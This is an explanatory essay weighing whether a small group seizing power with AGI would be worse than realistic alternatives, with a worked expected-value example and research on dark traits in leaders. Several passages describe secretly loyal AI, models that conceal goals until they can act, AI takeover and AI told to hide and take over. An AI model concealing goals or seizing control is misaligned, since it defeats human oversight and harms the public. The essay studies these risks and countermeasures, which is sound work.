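# Whether a small group seizing power with AGI would be worse than the realistic alternatives

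## What a power grab with AGI is and what it is compared with

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as human experts. A power grab with AGI happens when one person or a small group uses such AI to gain control of a major state, or of the whole world, without legitimate authority. This is now one of the main worries of researchers who study where advanced AI may lead, alongside the older worry that AI systems will escape human control. Most writing on power grabs assumes that one would be among the worst possible outcomes. That may well be right, but it depends on what would happen if nobody seized power, or if somebody else did so later, and few people have spelled out those alternatives.

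Coups long predate AI and take two main forms. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, described both in an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, officers use armed force to displace a government. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state weakens the courts and the legislature until nothing checks his power. Davidson's best example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. A power grab with AGI could take either form, or it could start inside an AI company. The executive form has no clear starting date, so people may disagree for years about whether a power grab is under way.

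AGI might not stay at the human level for long. AI that can do AI research can speed up the development of its successors, which could lead to superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human or human organisation. Intent-aligned AI reliably does what its operator wants, whether or not that is good for others, so it would obey a tyrant too. An AI with good values of its own would refuse some of its operator's orders.

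A power grab with AGI could last longer and reach further than the coups of the last century. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar raise both points in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coup leaders could use AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals far into the future, perhaps indefinitely. This is usually called lock-in, meaning a state of affairs that becomes close to impossible to change. And if rapid progress in AI gave one country dominance over all the others, whoever seized that country could end up in control of the rest of the world. The three researchers name the United States as the country at the frontier now, and China as a possible one later. A coup that stayed inside one country and ended with the ruler's death would be a disaster on a familiar scale. A power grab is hard to compare with other futures only when it is both global and permanent, or close to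 it.

### Why AGI could let a few people take power

No ruler has ever governed alone. In *These Parchment Barriers* (2026), Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but writes in a personal capacity, describes the people rulers have depended on. Soldiers and police supplied the force, a large bureaucracy carried out the orders, and taxpayers had to be willing to fund it all. Even dictators needed all of these people, and all of them could refuse. Davidson mentions a military coup in Ghana after which discontent became so widespread that the officers handed power back to a more democratic government.

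AI could remove that veto by replacing the workers who might strike and the soldiers who might refuse orders. *Against Against Handover* (2026) argues that democracy holds because would-be tyrants need workers and soldiers who believe in it, and that once AI has replaced both, the defenders of freedom have to win every time while a would-be dictator has to win only once. The state would also depend less on taxing its citizens. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* compares this with rentier states, mostly oil exporters, which live off a resource rather than their citizens' incomes and tend to have a poor political record.

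Researchers take this seriously because AI might replace people on a very large scale. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of an AI system around the clock if the system used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does, which is a large assumption. Armies and police forces do largely physical work, and building robots that match people at every physical task would also require significant technical progress.

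Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors, one of which is AI that is openly loyal to the leaders of an institution. An army or a ministry, for example, might replace staff with AI systems that take their orders from the person at the top. They do not expect this by default, since public and legal pressure would favor AI that obeys rules as well as superiors. But leaders have everyday reasons to want obedient staff, even if they have no plan to seize power, and it is hard to specify what an AI should do when an order conflicts with the law. The risk could therefore grow without a conspiracy, through procurement decisions that each looked reasonable.

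Secret loyalty is harder to anticipate because the AI system appears to serve the law or the public while it advances the interests of one hidden master. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the most likely source, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries. Researchers have built small demonstration models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. These show that secret loyalty is possible in principle, but they are far less advanced than a system that could pass military testing. Secret loyalty would be hardest to detect if the developer were technically far ahead of the people who inspect its work.

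The remaining factor is exclusive access, which means that only a few people can use AI with decisive abilities in fields such as weapons research, strategy, persuasion and cyber offence. Exclusive access would also make both kinds of loyalty easier to bring about. Its likelihood depends on how far the leading AI project is ahead of the rest. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another, and that their products are fairly interchangeable. She worries that this closeness could offer no protection in an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research. A lead of a few months, which matters little at the current pace, might matter a great deal if progress were much faster.

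All three factors require AI much more capable than what existed in April 2025, when Forethought published the paper, and both kinds of loyalty also require governments and armies to use such AI in important roles. The three researchers think that countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early. Their recommendations include audits for hidden loyalties, several independent suppliers of military AI, and a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

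Estimates of the overall probability are rough. A forum writer, nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, gives about a 23% chance of a future that fewer than 25 people control, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which could see the danger and has the means to stop it. The figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so they are useful mainly for ranking the routes. In one of the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, and its ruler would not need a coup at home.

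### What might happen instead

The realistic alternatives to a power grab with AGI are other futures with AGI and one in which people stop building it, not the world as it is now. Power today is unequal but still spread out. *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but over two billion live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. Stopping a power grab would not preserve this arrangement, because AGI and the pressures it creates would still exist.

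The alternative most similar to an early power grab by those who first control AGI is a later power grab by someone else. If the leaders of one AI company fail or never try, a head of state or a rival government might succeed some years later. Preventing the first power grab might then change only who rules and when. This possibility deserves less weight if the safeguards that stop one attempt would also stop the next.

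A muddled outcome is a future in which no one steers events or gains lasting control, and competition and weak institutions shape what happens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the main account of how this could go wrong without anyone intending harm. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation to function. As AI outcompetes people at work, decision-making and even companionship, those who keep relying on humans lose out to those who do not. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Attempts to repair one part of the system meet pressure from the others, because companies can use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could permanently lose their influence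 this way. A muddled outcome could also go wrong faster, if the spread of AI lets many people build weapons capable of mass harm.

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control against the will of the humans who built them. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a series of lectures on this danger. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he puts the chance at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better, but still considers the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies. If estimates near his are right, AI takeover is a large part of what a human power grab should be compared with.

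The hopeful alternative is a shared outcome, in which many people control powerful AI through working, accountable institutions. Its advocates want different things. The technologist Ramez Naam wants many AIs in many hands, including openly published models, so that defenders have tools as good as attackers' and the AIs can check one another. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) says he would reconsider if he came to believe a single AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. Ball wants a balance of power, but not the most radical decentralisation. In his view, the balance has failed if any malicious individual can trivially harm millions, or if one company or a small group of companies controls the economy.

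People disagree about whether a shared outcome is possible. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* is by someone who once thought the best protection was for good people to reach AGI first, but now thinks that even good people will be tempted to abuse their power and that there is a genuine alternative in which power never becomes that concentrated. Sceptics answer that somebody has to choose a superintelligence's goals, and that whoever does so holds all the power from then on, however kindly they use it. They have a point about the power involved in choosing the goals, but it is less clear that one company's leaders must choose them alone and in secret.

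Some writers want humans to deliberately put aligned AI in positions of control, which they call handover. This is not an AI takeover, because humans would consent to it, and it could resemble a shared outcome or a dictatorship depending on whose interests the AI serves. The last alternative is a halt to AI development. *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), which opposes handover, argues that every rival plan except not building superintelligence is either worse than handover or too unstable to last. Some politicians also want a halt. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, from November 2026, quotes the US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Christiano wants a slowdown now, until security and governance are good enough to allow a harder stop later. Unlike the other alternatives, a halt may not last. If it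 ended, one of the other outcomes would follow, and the case for halting rests partly on the hope that the odds would have improved by then.

One of these futures can lead to another. A group might stage a coup with AI systems that only seemed loyal, and Forethought notes that the coup could succeed for a while before the systems took power for themselves. A muddle could also end with a single winner.

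### Where the question came from

In a 2025 post on what could most improve a world with AGI, the philosopher William MacAskill put preventing autocracy first because he thinks superintelligence by its nature concentrates power. In his view, human labour loses its value, and an army can in principle answer to one person. The computer scientist Wei Dai replied by asking why a coup with AI would be worse than the alternative in expectation, meaning on average across all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Dai did not argue that a coup would be good, and he said he was quite uncertain. He had found three reasons in a podcast interview with MacAskill, concerning the character of likely dictators, the conditions for moral progress and the gains from trade between people with different values, but he doubted that any of them settled the matter.

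In 2026, two writers on the forum LessWrong, Seth Herd and the pseudonymous cousin_it, followed with a fuller debate about how dangerous it would be if powerful AI obeyed one person or a handful of people. They exchanged private drafts for about a month, revising their statements in response to each other over some ten rounds, and still disagreed when they published. Their subject differed slightly from a power grab because they asked what concentrated control would lead to, however the controllers gained it. A verdict on their debate therefore doesn't cover the wrong done in seizing power or the deaths the attempt might cause.

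In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, the long companion to his debate statement, Herd (2026) predicts with 90–99% confidence that one person in secure control of ASI would produce good or very good results in the long run. He puts the risk of a truly horrible ruler at 1–10%, and stresses that his uncertainty is large. He calls concentration at most a "best-of-bad-options" future. He is more afraid of many people having AI that can invent new weapons or build still stronger AI. He would be undecided between the two dangers if he did not also worry about badly misaligned AI, which becomes more likely as more parties race to build it. However, he would rather see the AI of the near future in many hands.

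cousin_it thinks that rulers with unaccountable power over everyone else would probably treat them badly, and that many AIs belonging to many people offer a much better chance of a good future. He does not expect small groups with AI to be able to threaten the whole world, because everyone else's defences would improve as well.

Both men would rather not face this choice. cousin_it would prefer that nobody build powerful AI, or that the AI act on human morality instead of one person's orders. Herd says that a slowdown or pause would be better than concentration of power if the world could achieve one, and he too would prefer an ASI with good values to an obedient one. He argues about the remaining options because he thinks the world is unlikely to stop and expects the first very powerful AI systems to be obedient.

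## How the comparison is calculated

Nobody can know in advance who would seize power or how they would rule, so the value of an early power grab has to be an average. One lists the kinds of ruler who might end up in control, estimates how good the future would be under each, and weights each estimate by the probability of getting that ruler. Preventing the power grab is a gamble too, because any of several alternatives could follow. The comparison is therefore between two sums:

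Value of an early power grab = sum over kinds of ruler of (probability of that ruler × value of the future under them)

Value of no early power grab = sum over alternatives of (probability of that alternative × its value)

The alternatives are a later power grab, a muddled outcome, an AI takeover and a shared outcome. A later power grab could also put different kinds of ruler in charge, so its value is another average over possible rulers. A halt to AI development counts as a separate alternative only if it would last, because a temporary halt just changes the probabilities of the other four.

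These sums cover how the future turns out and leave out the wrong done in taking power. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how good the long-run future could be, MacAskill (2025) sets aside the similar question of whether a truly great future has to come about through a just or legitimate process. Anyone who thinks it does can assign a lower value to every usurper's rule, or hold that some acts are forbidden whatever the totals are. The sums also assume that the power grab has succeeded, and an attempt that might fail has a different value.

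### The baseline

The future under a dictator should be compared with what would otherwise happen. Achieving 40% of what the best future offers would be a great loss if the alternatives would have averaged 60%, and an improvement if they would have averaged 20%. A dictator's values would almost certainly be worse than ideal, but so are those of most voters, parliaments and company boards, so falling short of the ideal doesn't show that a power grab would be worse than the alternatives. Comparing a power grab with extinction is just as misleading, because almost any tolerable tyranny would be better than extinction.

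Commenters on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, a post comparing a human usurper with AI systems that seize power, discussed a similar problem. One said that people tend to ask what it would take for the future to go really well, and that the answer probably includes human control of AGI. In that commenter's view, someone deciding whether to work on alignment should instead compare the average world where humans control AGI with the average world where AI is in control. Another narrowed the comparison to worlds where people only just solve alignment and worlds where they only just fail.

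Safeguards against a coup make a difference only in worlds where somebody would otherwise have carried one out, and those worlds probably have weaker courts or a more ruthless head of state than average. MacAskill argues similarly that a world that comes close to extinction probably suffers from poor coordination, bad leadership or some lasting weakness, so its future is likely to be worse than average even if it is rescued. The comparison should therefore use the probability of a shared outcome in a world that has just come close to a coup. That probability might still be fairly high if good courts and audits stopped the coup, since they would still exist afterwards. It could be a good deal lower if the plotters were merely unlucky.

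### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Extinction is worth 0, the best feasible future is worth 1, and a future worse than extinction has a negative value. One can define the best feasible future as MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse do, as what humanity would achieve at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

Suppose an early power grab has a 5% chance of producing a terrible ruler (worth −1), a 60% chance of a mediocre one (0.3) and a 35% chance of a good one (0.7). The expected value is 0.375.

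Without an early power grab, there is a 30% chance of a later one. The later rulers are somewhat worse than the early ones, with 10% terrible, 65% mediocre and 25% good, so a later power grab has an expected value of 0.27. There is also a 30% chance of a muddled outcome (valued at 0.3), a 15% chance of an AI takeover (0.05) and a 25% chance of a shared outcome (0.8). The probability-weighted total is 0.3785. The table divides the later power grab among its three kinds of ruler.

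| Future | Value | Probability after an early power grab | Probability without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrible ruler | −1 | 5% | 3% |
| Mediocre ruler | 0.3 | 60% | 19.5% |
| Good ruler | 0.7 | 35% | 7.5% |
| Muddled outcome | 0.3 | – | 30% |
| AI takeover | 0.05 | – | 15% |
| Shared outcome | 0.8 | – | 25% |
| **Total value** | | **0.375** | **0.3785** |

Preventing the early power grab comes out ahead by 0.0035, which is far too little to rely on. The order would reverse if early rulers were one percentage point more likely to be good and one point less likely to be mediocre, and nobody can estimate a future dictator's character that precisely.

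The shared outcome has a probability of only 25%, but it supplies more than half of the total without an early power grab. If its probability drops to 15% and that of the muddled outcome rises to 40%, the total falls to 0.3285 and the early power grab scores clearly higher. The two sides are equal when the shared outcome has a probability of about 24%, again with the difference added to the muddled outcome. Naam, who expects many AIs in many hands to check one another, would presumably give the shared outcome a higher probability. Anyone persuaded by *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* would give it a much lower one. That post predicts that if AGI obeys its users and nobody acts to stop its spread, more and more people will have AGI that can improve itself, until someone tells theirs to hide, improve itself and take over.

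Making the terrible ruler worse has the opposite effect. If that outcome is valued at −5 instead of −1, the early power grab is worth 0.175 and its absence 0.2585. Both totals fall, but the early power grab loses more because it carries a 5% chance of a terrible ruler, compared with 3% otherwise. The example gives the muddled outcome a single average value, which could hide a small chance of something as bad as a terrible ruler. If one muddled outcome in fifteen were that bad, the risk would be 5% on both sides, and the early power grab would no longer lose more.

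The example also treats AI takeover unevenly, assuming that the usurper's AI obeys but leaving a 15% chance of AI takeover if nobody seizes power early. If AI is reliably obedient in both cases, that 15% should be spread over the other alternatives in proportion to their probabilities, which raises the total without an early power grab to about 0.436. If AI is equally unreliable in both cases, the early power grab should carry the same 15% risk, which lowers its value to about 0.326. Either correction makes the early power grab look clearly worse. The uneven treatment is fair only if the power grab would make AI takeover less likely, perhaps by ending a race between developers. Herd's case for concentrated power relies partly on this effect.

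### Three ways to value a future

People who agree on every probability can still disagree about the totals because they value futures differently. The totals depend heavily on the value given to mediocre futures, in which people live tolerably but much of what was possible is lost. The example values both a mediocre ruler and a muddled outcome at 0.3. If that figure rises above one third, the early power grab has the higher total, because it leads to a mediocre future 60% of the time, compared with 49.5% without it.

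Someone who cares mainly about the welfare of people alive now may well put the figure above one third. If a mediocre ruler kept billions of people healthy and fairly comfortable, most of them might get much of what they could hope for from any future. If both mediocre futures are valued at 0.7, the early power grab is worth 0.615 and avoiding it is worth about 0.577. But the example doesn't count deaths and repression during the seizure of power, which also matter a lot on this view.

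The result changes if the standard is how well people use resources over the very long run. The reachable universe could support vastly more life than Earth can, so a pleasant Earth that left everything else unused would be worth almost nothing by this standard. If both mediocre futures are worth 0.01, almost all the value comes from good rulers and shared outcomes, so the early power grab is worth about 0.20, compared with about 0.235 without it.

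MacAskill is close to this view. He thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving the century, but that the future would then be less than 10% as good as it could be. Using exactly 80% and 10%, he calculates that removing every risk to survival would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future (20 percentage points times 10%). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% times the missing 90%), which is 36 times as much. By his standard, the values in the worked example are far too high, and the comparison should depend mostly on which side has the better chance of producing a future close to the best.

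A third approach is to give priority to avoiding extreme suffering. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things such as happiness, after allowing for uncertainty about ethics. If a terrible ruler caused as much suffering as the best future contains happiness, the future under that ruler would be worth between −4 and −10. At −10, the early power grab has a total of −0.075, which is worse than extinction, while a future without it is still worth about 0.11. Someone who cared only about extreme suffering could ignore most of the table and compare 5% with 3%. MacAskill, however, suspects that work to make good futures better is generally a higher priority than work against extreme suffering, partly because he expects missed opportunities to be more common than the creation of bad things.

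### Published attempts to rate futures

*Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, by Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger (2022), gives the most detailed ratings. Both are from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about misaligned AI. They sort outcomes into seven grades. A "Strong Utopia" realises at least 95% of the future's potential value, and a "Weak Utopia" realises less. A universe full of lives about as good as that of a fairly happy person in 2022 ranks only third, as "Pretty Good", which shows how much they expect from the best futures. Next are two "Meh" grades, one with much conscious experience and one without, which extend down to the value of an empty universe. The last two grades are dystopias, which are worse than an empty universe.

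Soares then gave rough odds of each grade for four scenarios: humans whose superintelligence aims at what they would ideally want, humans who never develop superintelligence, aliens who arrive with their own superintelligence, and misaligned AI. For misaligned AI, he gave about a 90% chance of a universe with little or no conscious experience. For humans who never develop superintelligence, he added up alternatives much as the formula above does, with a 50% chance that evolved aliens overpower humanity, a 30% chance that misaligned alien-built AI does, and a 20% chance that humans keep control of their part of the universe. He warned that all these figures were off the cuff.

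None of the four scenarios is a power grab. An AI that obeys a usurper is aligned with the usurper but doesn't pursue what humanity would ideally want. One reader of the ratings thought this omission was important and gave substantial probability to a takeover by a more or less random person or group, such as a government leader or a corporate board. The reader thought the result could range from a loss of 20 or 30% of the future's value to an outcome far worse than a future with no value.

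The reply was that such middling results are unlikely. On this view, achieving even 1% of the future's potential would be so hard that anyone who managed it would probably achieve 10% or 99% as well, just as someone who has found 999 digits of a thousand-digit combination is nearly done. If so, values like 0.3 should be rare in this calculation, and most rulers should score close to 0 or 1. The argument assumes that almost all of the best futures have similar requirements. It is much weaker for someone who counts the welfare of people alive now, most of whom would be glad of a future that achieved 30% of its potential.

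Another reader objected that the ratings came without a definition of value, and asked whose ideals to use. The person who replied said people should use their own conception of what is good. They favoured "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. They also predicted that working this out from their brain alone would give the same answers as working it out from everyone's. If that held for any ruler, it would matter much less who seized power. But the person making the prediction expected to want everyone else's wishes taken into account, and a usurper might not.

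Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that people who expect superintelligence and think everything depends on alignment commonly believe that futures are either superb or worthless. *Why I do not have bimodal prediction on future value* rejects this belief. A forecaster who holds it has little to estimate besides the probability of doom and the date of AGI. A power grab with obedient AI fits poorly into such a forecast, because it would count as a success for alignment even if the ruler were evil.

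The assumed population of each future can determine the result of the comparison. *P(utopia) is more important than P(doom)* calculates that a future with superintelligence aligned to normal human values is worth very little compared with utopia. A critic pointed out that the calculation allows only ten billion people per star in the lesser future, fewer than current forecasts expect Earth alone to support without help from AGI. A larger population would give that future a larger share of the total value.

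Some writers describe possible futures without assigning them probabilities. In *Five Worlds of AI*, Aaronson and Barak sketch five, from "AI-Fizzle" to "Paperclipalypse", and note that humanity could move from one to another over time. A commenter on Herd and cousin_it's debate, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few* (2026), set out good and bad cases for both concentrated and distributed control. The worst case under both was the end of humanity, so ranking them requires some idea of how likely each case is.

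Herd wants people to calculate these risks as well as they can in advance, because he thinks the decisions may come soon. Another commenter explained that this is hard because the answer depends on how fast AI improves, whether rapid improvement happens in one place or many, whether attack or defence has the advantage in each field, and how inequality of power and wealth affects people's overall welfare.

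## What kind of person would end up in control

In the worked example, an early usurper had a 5% chance of being a terrible ruler. The real figure depends on what kind of person tends to end up with this much power, and the usual answer is pessimistic. In the podcast interview that Dai quoted, MacAskill said that a successful global dictator would probably have worse values than is ideal, because the process of becoming one selects for Machiavellianism, sadism and other dark triad traits.

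Psychologists call three personality traits the "dark triad": Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Machiavellian people manipulate and deceive others to get what they want. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance and of what they are owed. Psychopathic people lack empathy and guilt, and behave recklessly and antisocially. Some psychologists add a fourth trait, sadism, which is the enjoyment of other people's suffering, and call the four the "dark tetrad". People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others. People have these traits to different degrees, so the number of "psychopaths" in a population depends on the cutoff used.

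### The selection argument and Dai's reply

*What is malevolence?*, a review of research on dark traits, collects evidence that these traits make people both want power more and get better at gaining it. One study linked all four dark traits to a stronger desire for power. Narcissists often charm people at first, although the effect can wear off, and Machiavellian people are good at long-term planning. People high in psychopathy manipulate others readily and may feel bound by fewer moral rules. However, psychopathy is also associated with prison and homelessness, especially in people who are both callous and impulsive. The callous people who reach powerful positions are probably those who can control their impulses.

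In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, Davidson adds that people vary massively in how moral they are, so a process that favours the least moral could put someone dreadful in charge. If everyone fell between kind and slightly selfish, even strong selection would do limited harm. Davidson expects the person who seizes power to be a self-obsessed, dark-triad type, and he thinks humans are more likely than AI systems to do evil out of sadism or revenge. He also sees a limit to the argument, since such people often treat others badly for personal gain, and a world leader surrounded by abundance would have less to gain.

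Davidson points out that someone's willingness to seize power depends mostly on how much they respect the law and other people's freedom, and only partly on what they want in the long run. A person with generous goals and few scruples could therefore stage a coup too, convinced that the result would justify it. This weakens the selection for cruelty, but it still leaves a selection for people who allow themselves to break rules for a cause, and they may do so again once they rule.

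Dai agreed that power has historically gone to people with dark traits, but he doubted that taking over the world with AI would favour the same traits. It might require less political manoeuvring and less will to dominate other people, and more technical foresight and appreciation of what is at stake. He also had a low opinion of the average person's values, and was unsure that an AI-enabled dictator's values would be worse in expectation.

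His point about foresight fits company leaders better than heads of state, who reach office through ordinary politics before AI can help them seize more power. Most of the risk in nonplus's forecast involves a head of government. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that presidents, chief executives and very rich people already have a lot of power, so they could seize more using AI that isn't capable enough to take over from nothing by itself. Their existing power also gives them an advantage over a far-sighted outsider. Most plausible usurpers would therefore have already come through the old kind of selection.

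Foresight doesn't guarantee good character either. *What is malevolence?* describes communal narcissists, who see themselves as exceptionally caring and want admiration for it, and suggests that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good, may appeal to them. A founder who believed that only he could develop AGI safely might fully understand the stakes and still be a narcissist.

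### How common dark traits are

Survey data give some support to Dai's low opinion of average values. *What is malevolence?* draws on answers from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries to 16 questions about ruthless self-interest. Almost 17% agreed or strongly agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21% said they would take a punch if someone they disliked received two. Nearly 12% disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. Agreeing with a statement in a questionnaire has no consequences, so some people may not have answered sincerely, but people also have reasons to hide such wishes.

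A low average does less to excuse dictatorship than it might seem to, because even a dictator chosen by lot would be a bigger gamble than joint rule by everyone in the draw. When the whole population decides together, the majority can outvote the sixth who want to make somebody suffer. If one of them rules alone, there is a one-in-six chance that the ruler has this wish, and nobody can outvote him.

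Estimates of more serious traits depend heavily on definitions. A 2021 meta-analysis by Sanz-García and colleagues, described in the same review, pooled 16 samples with 11,497 adults in Western countries and put the prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5% (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 7.9%). The figure drops to 1.2% with a checklist that gives a lot of weight to criminal behaviour. The prevalence of narcissistic personality disorder is even less certain. A survey of 43,093 Americans yields a rate of 6.2% if at least one symptom has to cause social or occupational problems, and 1.0% if every symptom that counts towards the diagnosis has to cause distress or impairment. The stricter rule may suit a clinic, but it leaves out narcissists whose symptoms don't trouble them, who are better placed to gain power.

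### Dark traits among leaders

In *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) combined the results of 92 studies on psychopathic traits and leadership. People with these traits were somewhat more likely to become leaders and slightly less likely to be effective ones, but, as Medical News Today reported, the correlations were weak. In an Iowa State University news release (2018), Credé said there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

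The results differ between men and women, which the weak average doesn't show. In a summary of their work, Landay and Harms write that women are penalized for behaving in stereotypically male ways, while the selection of male leaders does not screen out psychopathic tendencies at all. They consider this a real concern because corporate and political leaders have so much power.

Sanz-García and colleagues found a psychopathy rate of 12.9% in samples from certain professional groups, including managers and executives. That is almost three times their estimate for adults in general. This doesn't necessarily contradict Landay and colleagues, because the rate can be clearly higher among people at the top even when the correlation across the whole population is weak.

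The effect grows as selection becomes stricter. Suppose a dark trait and success in gaining power both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.1 between them, so the trait accounts for 1% of the variation in success. If 2% of the population have the trait to a worrying degree, about 6% of the most successful one in a million would have it. With a correlation of 0.3, the share would be about 28%. These estimates assume that the same pattern holds at the very top, where there are too few people to check.

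A little evidence comes from politics. Maier and colleagues gave candidates for German state parliaments six questions about dark traits. The candidates scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale, which *What is malevolence?* calls substantial. But the two groups differ in age and much else, and both were describing themselves. Experts also tend to rate US presidents as more narcissistic than the general population.

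Dark traits can also make it harder to seize power. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 245 samples with 43,907 people and found that people higher in Machiavellianism and psychopathy did worse work. Harms says that subordinates hate psychopathic leaders, though the company's profits do not suffer. A plotter who works badly and whose staff hate him should be less likely to succeed. AI could remove much of this protection, because it could do the work competently and would have no reason to resent an unpleasant boss.

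### What past dictators add

In *Reducing long term risks from malevolent actors*, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue that Hitler, Mao and Stalin shared dark tetrad traits. They see a sign of colossal narcissism in the enormous resources that these three and most other dictators spent on personality cults.

The examples of Hitler, Mao and Stalin show that extremely malevolent people can gain near-total control of a major state. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because these men are famous for the harm they did. A fair estimate would need a list of everyone who seized power, including the little-known ones. It would also need evidence of their character from before they ruled, since holding power may have changed them.

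Managers and dictators each resemble a future usurper in some ways. There are enough managers to study statistically, but boards and superiors appoint them, and laws restrain them. Dictators held power more like a usurper's, but they needed soldiers, officials and crowds to follow them. A usurper with AGI might need far fewer followers, so a talent for inspiring or terrifying people would matter less, as Dai's reply implies. But research on political leaders suggests that ruthlessness and a taste for risk are more of an advantage in unstable times, and the arrival of AGI could be very unstable.

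The route to power also affects which evidence is relevant. *What is malevolence?* notes that its figures come mostly from Western democracies, and that some environments, such as North Korea's leadership, may select for malevolence so strongly that its prevalence in the population hardly matters. If an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, its ruler will already have risen through such an environment. For the head of an AI company, the studies of managers are a better guide, although few of the people studied had comparable ambitions or opportunities.

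Althaus worries about fanatical ideology as well as malevolent personalities, and notes that the two may be hard to separate because some people's psychology may draw them to fanatical beliefs. Stalin repeatedly risked prison and death for communism before he held power. Hitler was a vegetarian for moral reasons and described the slaughter of animals at dinner to put his colleagues off meat. Sincere moral conviction is therefore weak evidence that someone would be a safe ruler. A test for sadism would also miss a fanatic who believed that whole groups of people deserved severe punishment but didn't enjoy anyone's pain.

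### Herd's 1–10% estimate

Herd accepts that powerful people have somewhat worse temperaments than average. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, he estimates a 1–10% risk that the people most likely to gain control of AGI would produce a truly horrible ruler, meaning someone at the far end of the range for sadism and lack of empathy. He counts anyone who wishes others well more than ill as basically good, and he thinks this covers the vast majority of people, including most of those labelled psychopaths.

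The range is Herd's own judgement, not drawn from a dataset. He says he has not found better evidence or arguments in any direction. The research on dark traits is compatible with his range but cannot narrow it much. If 4.5% of adults are psychopaths and selection doubles or triples that share among people who seize power, between 9% and 14% of usurpers would be psychopaths, and only some of those would be sadists. Deriving Herd's range from these figures would require knowing what fraction would choose a horrible future, which no personality survey measures.

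A commenter on Herd's post thought he had defined evil too strictly. The commenter argued that ordinary evil people hurt others for a small profit or pleasure, even if they would not give up much to do it, and that Herd's own account suggested the powerful are often like this. Herd replied that even powerful people usually have more empathy than sadism, which he thinks is enough for a good future on average. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* goes further than Herd, arguing that Putin probably enjoys adoration and respect, but that neither requires his admirers to suffer. "CEV" here means what Putin would want after ideal reflection, and a real ruler might never reflect that well.

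Herd also applies the 1–10% range to very bad outcomes in general, including cases where a basically decent ruler makes a huge moral mistake, such as ignoring the suffering of sentient AI, and never corrects it. A ruler without any dark trait can make such a mistake, so the risk of a very bad outcome should be higher than the risk of a horrible person in charge.

Even taken at face value, Herd's range of 1% to 10% is too wide to settle the comparison. In the worked example, the future without an early power grab was worth 0.3785. An early power grab is worth more than that (0.427) if the chance of a terrible early ruler is 1%, but less (0.31) if the chance is 10%. Both values assume that only the chance of a mediocre ruler changes to make up the difference.

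### One ruler or a small group

Herd thinks a handful of people who seized power together and cooperated would be safer than one person, because roughly averaging their wishes would remove most of the risk that truly horrible values prevail. This depends on the AI being reliably set up so that no member could benefit from a power struggle.

Suppose a group has five members, each with an independent 5% chance of being terrible. If they decide everything by majority vote, at least three of them have to be terrible before the group acts terribly, and the chance of that is about 0.1%. If the most ruthless member always pushes the others out, one terrible member is enough, and the chance of having at least one is about 23%. The members' characters would not actually be independent, because conspirators choose one another and a ruthless leader will prefer people who don't object. The more alike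 the members are, the closer both figures move to the 5% risk of a single ruler.

The Soviet leadership went through both kinds of group rule. A few months after Lenin died in 1924, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, had seven full members. Stalin was one of them, and as general secretary he had great influence over appointments throughout the party. He sided with some colleagues against others until he had defeated them all. By the end of 1940 the other six were dead. Zinoviev, Kamenev, Bukharin and Rykov had been shot after show trials, Tomsky had killed himself, and a Soviet agent had murdered Trotsky in Mexico. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors executed Lavrentiy Beria, his former secret police chief, but after that the top leaders stopped killing their defeated rivals. When they removed Khrushchev in 1964, they let him retire.

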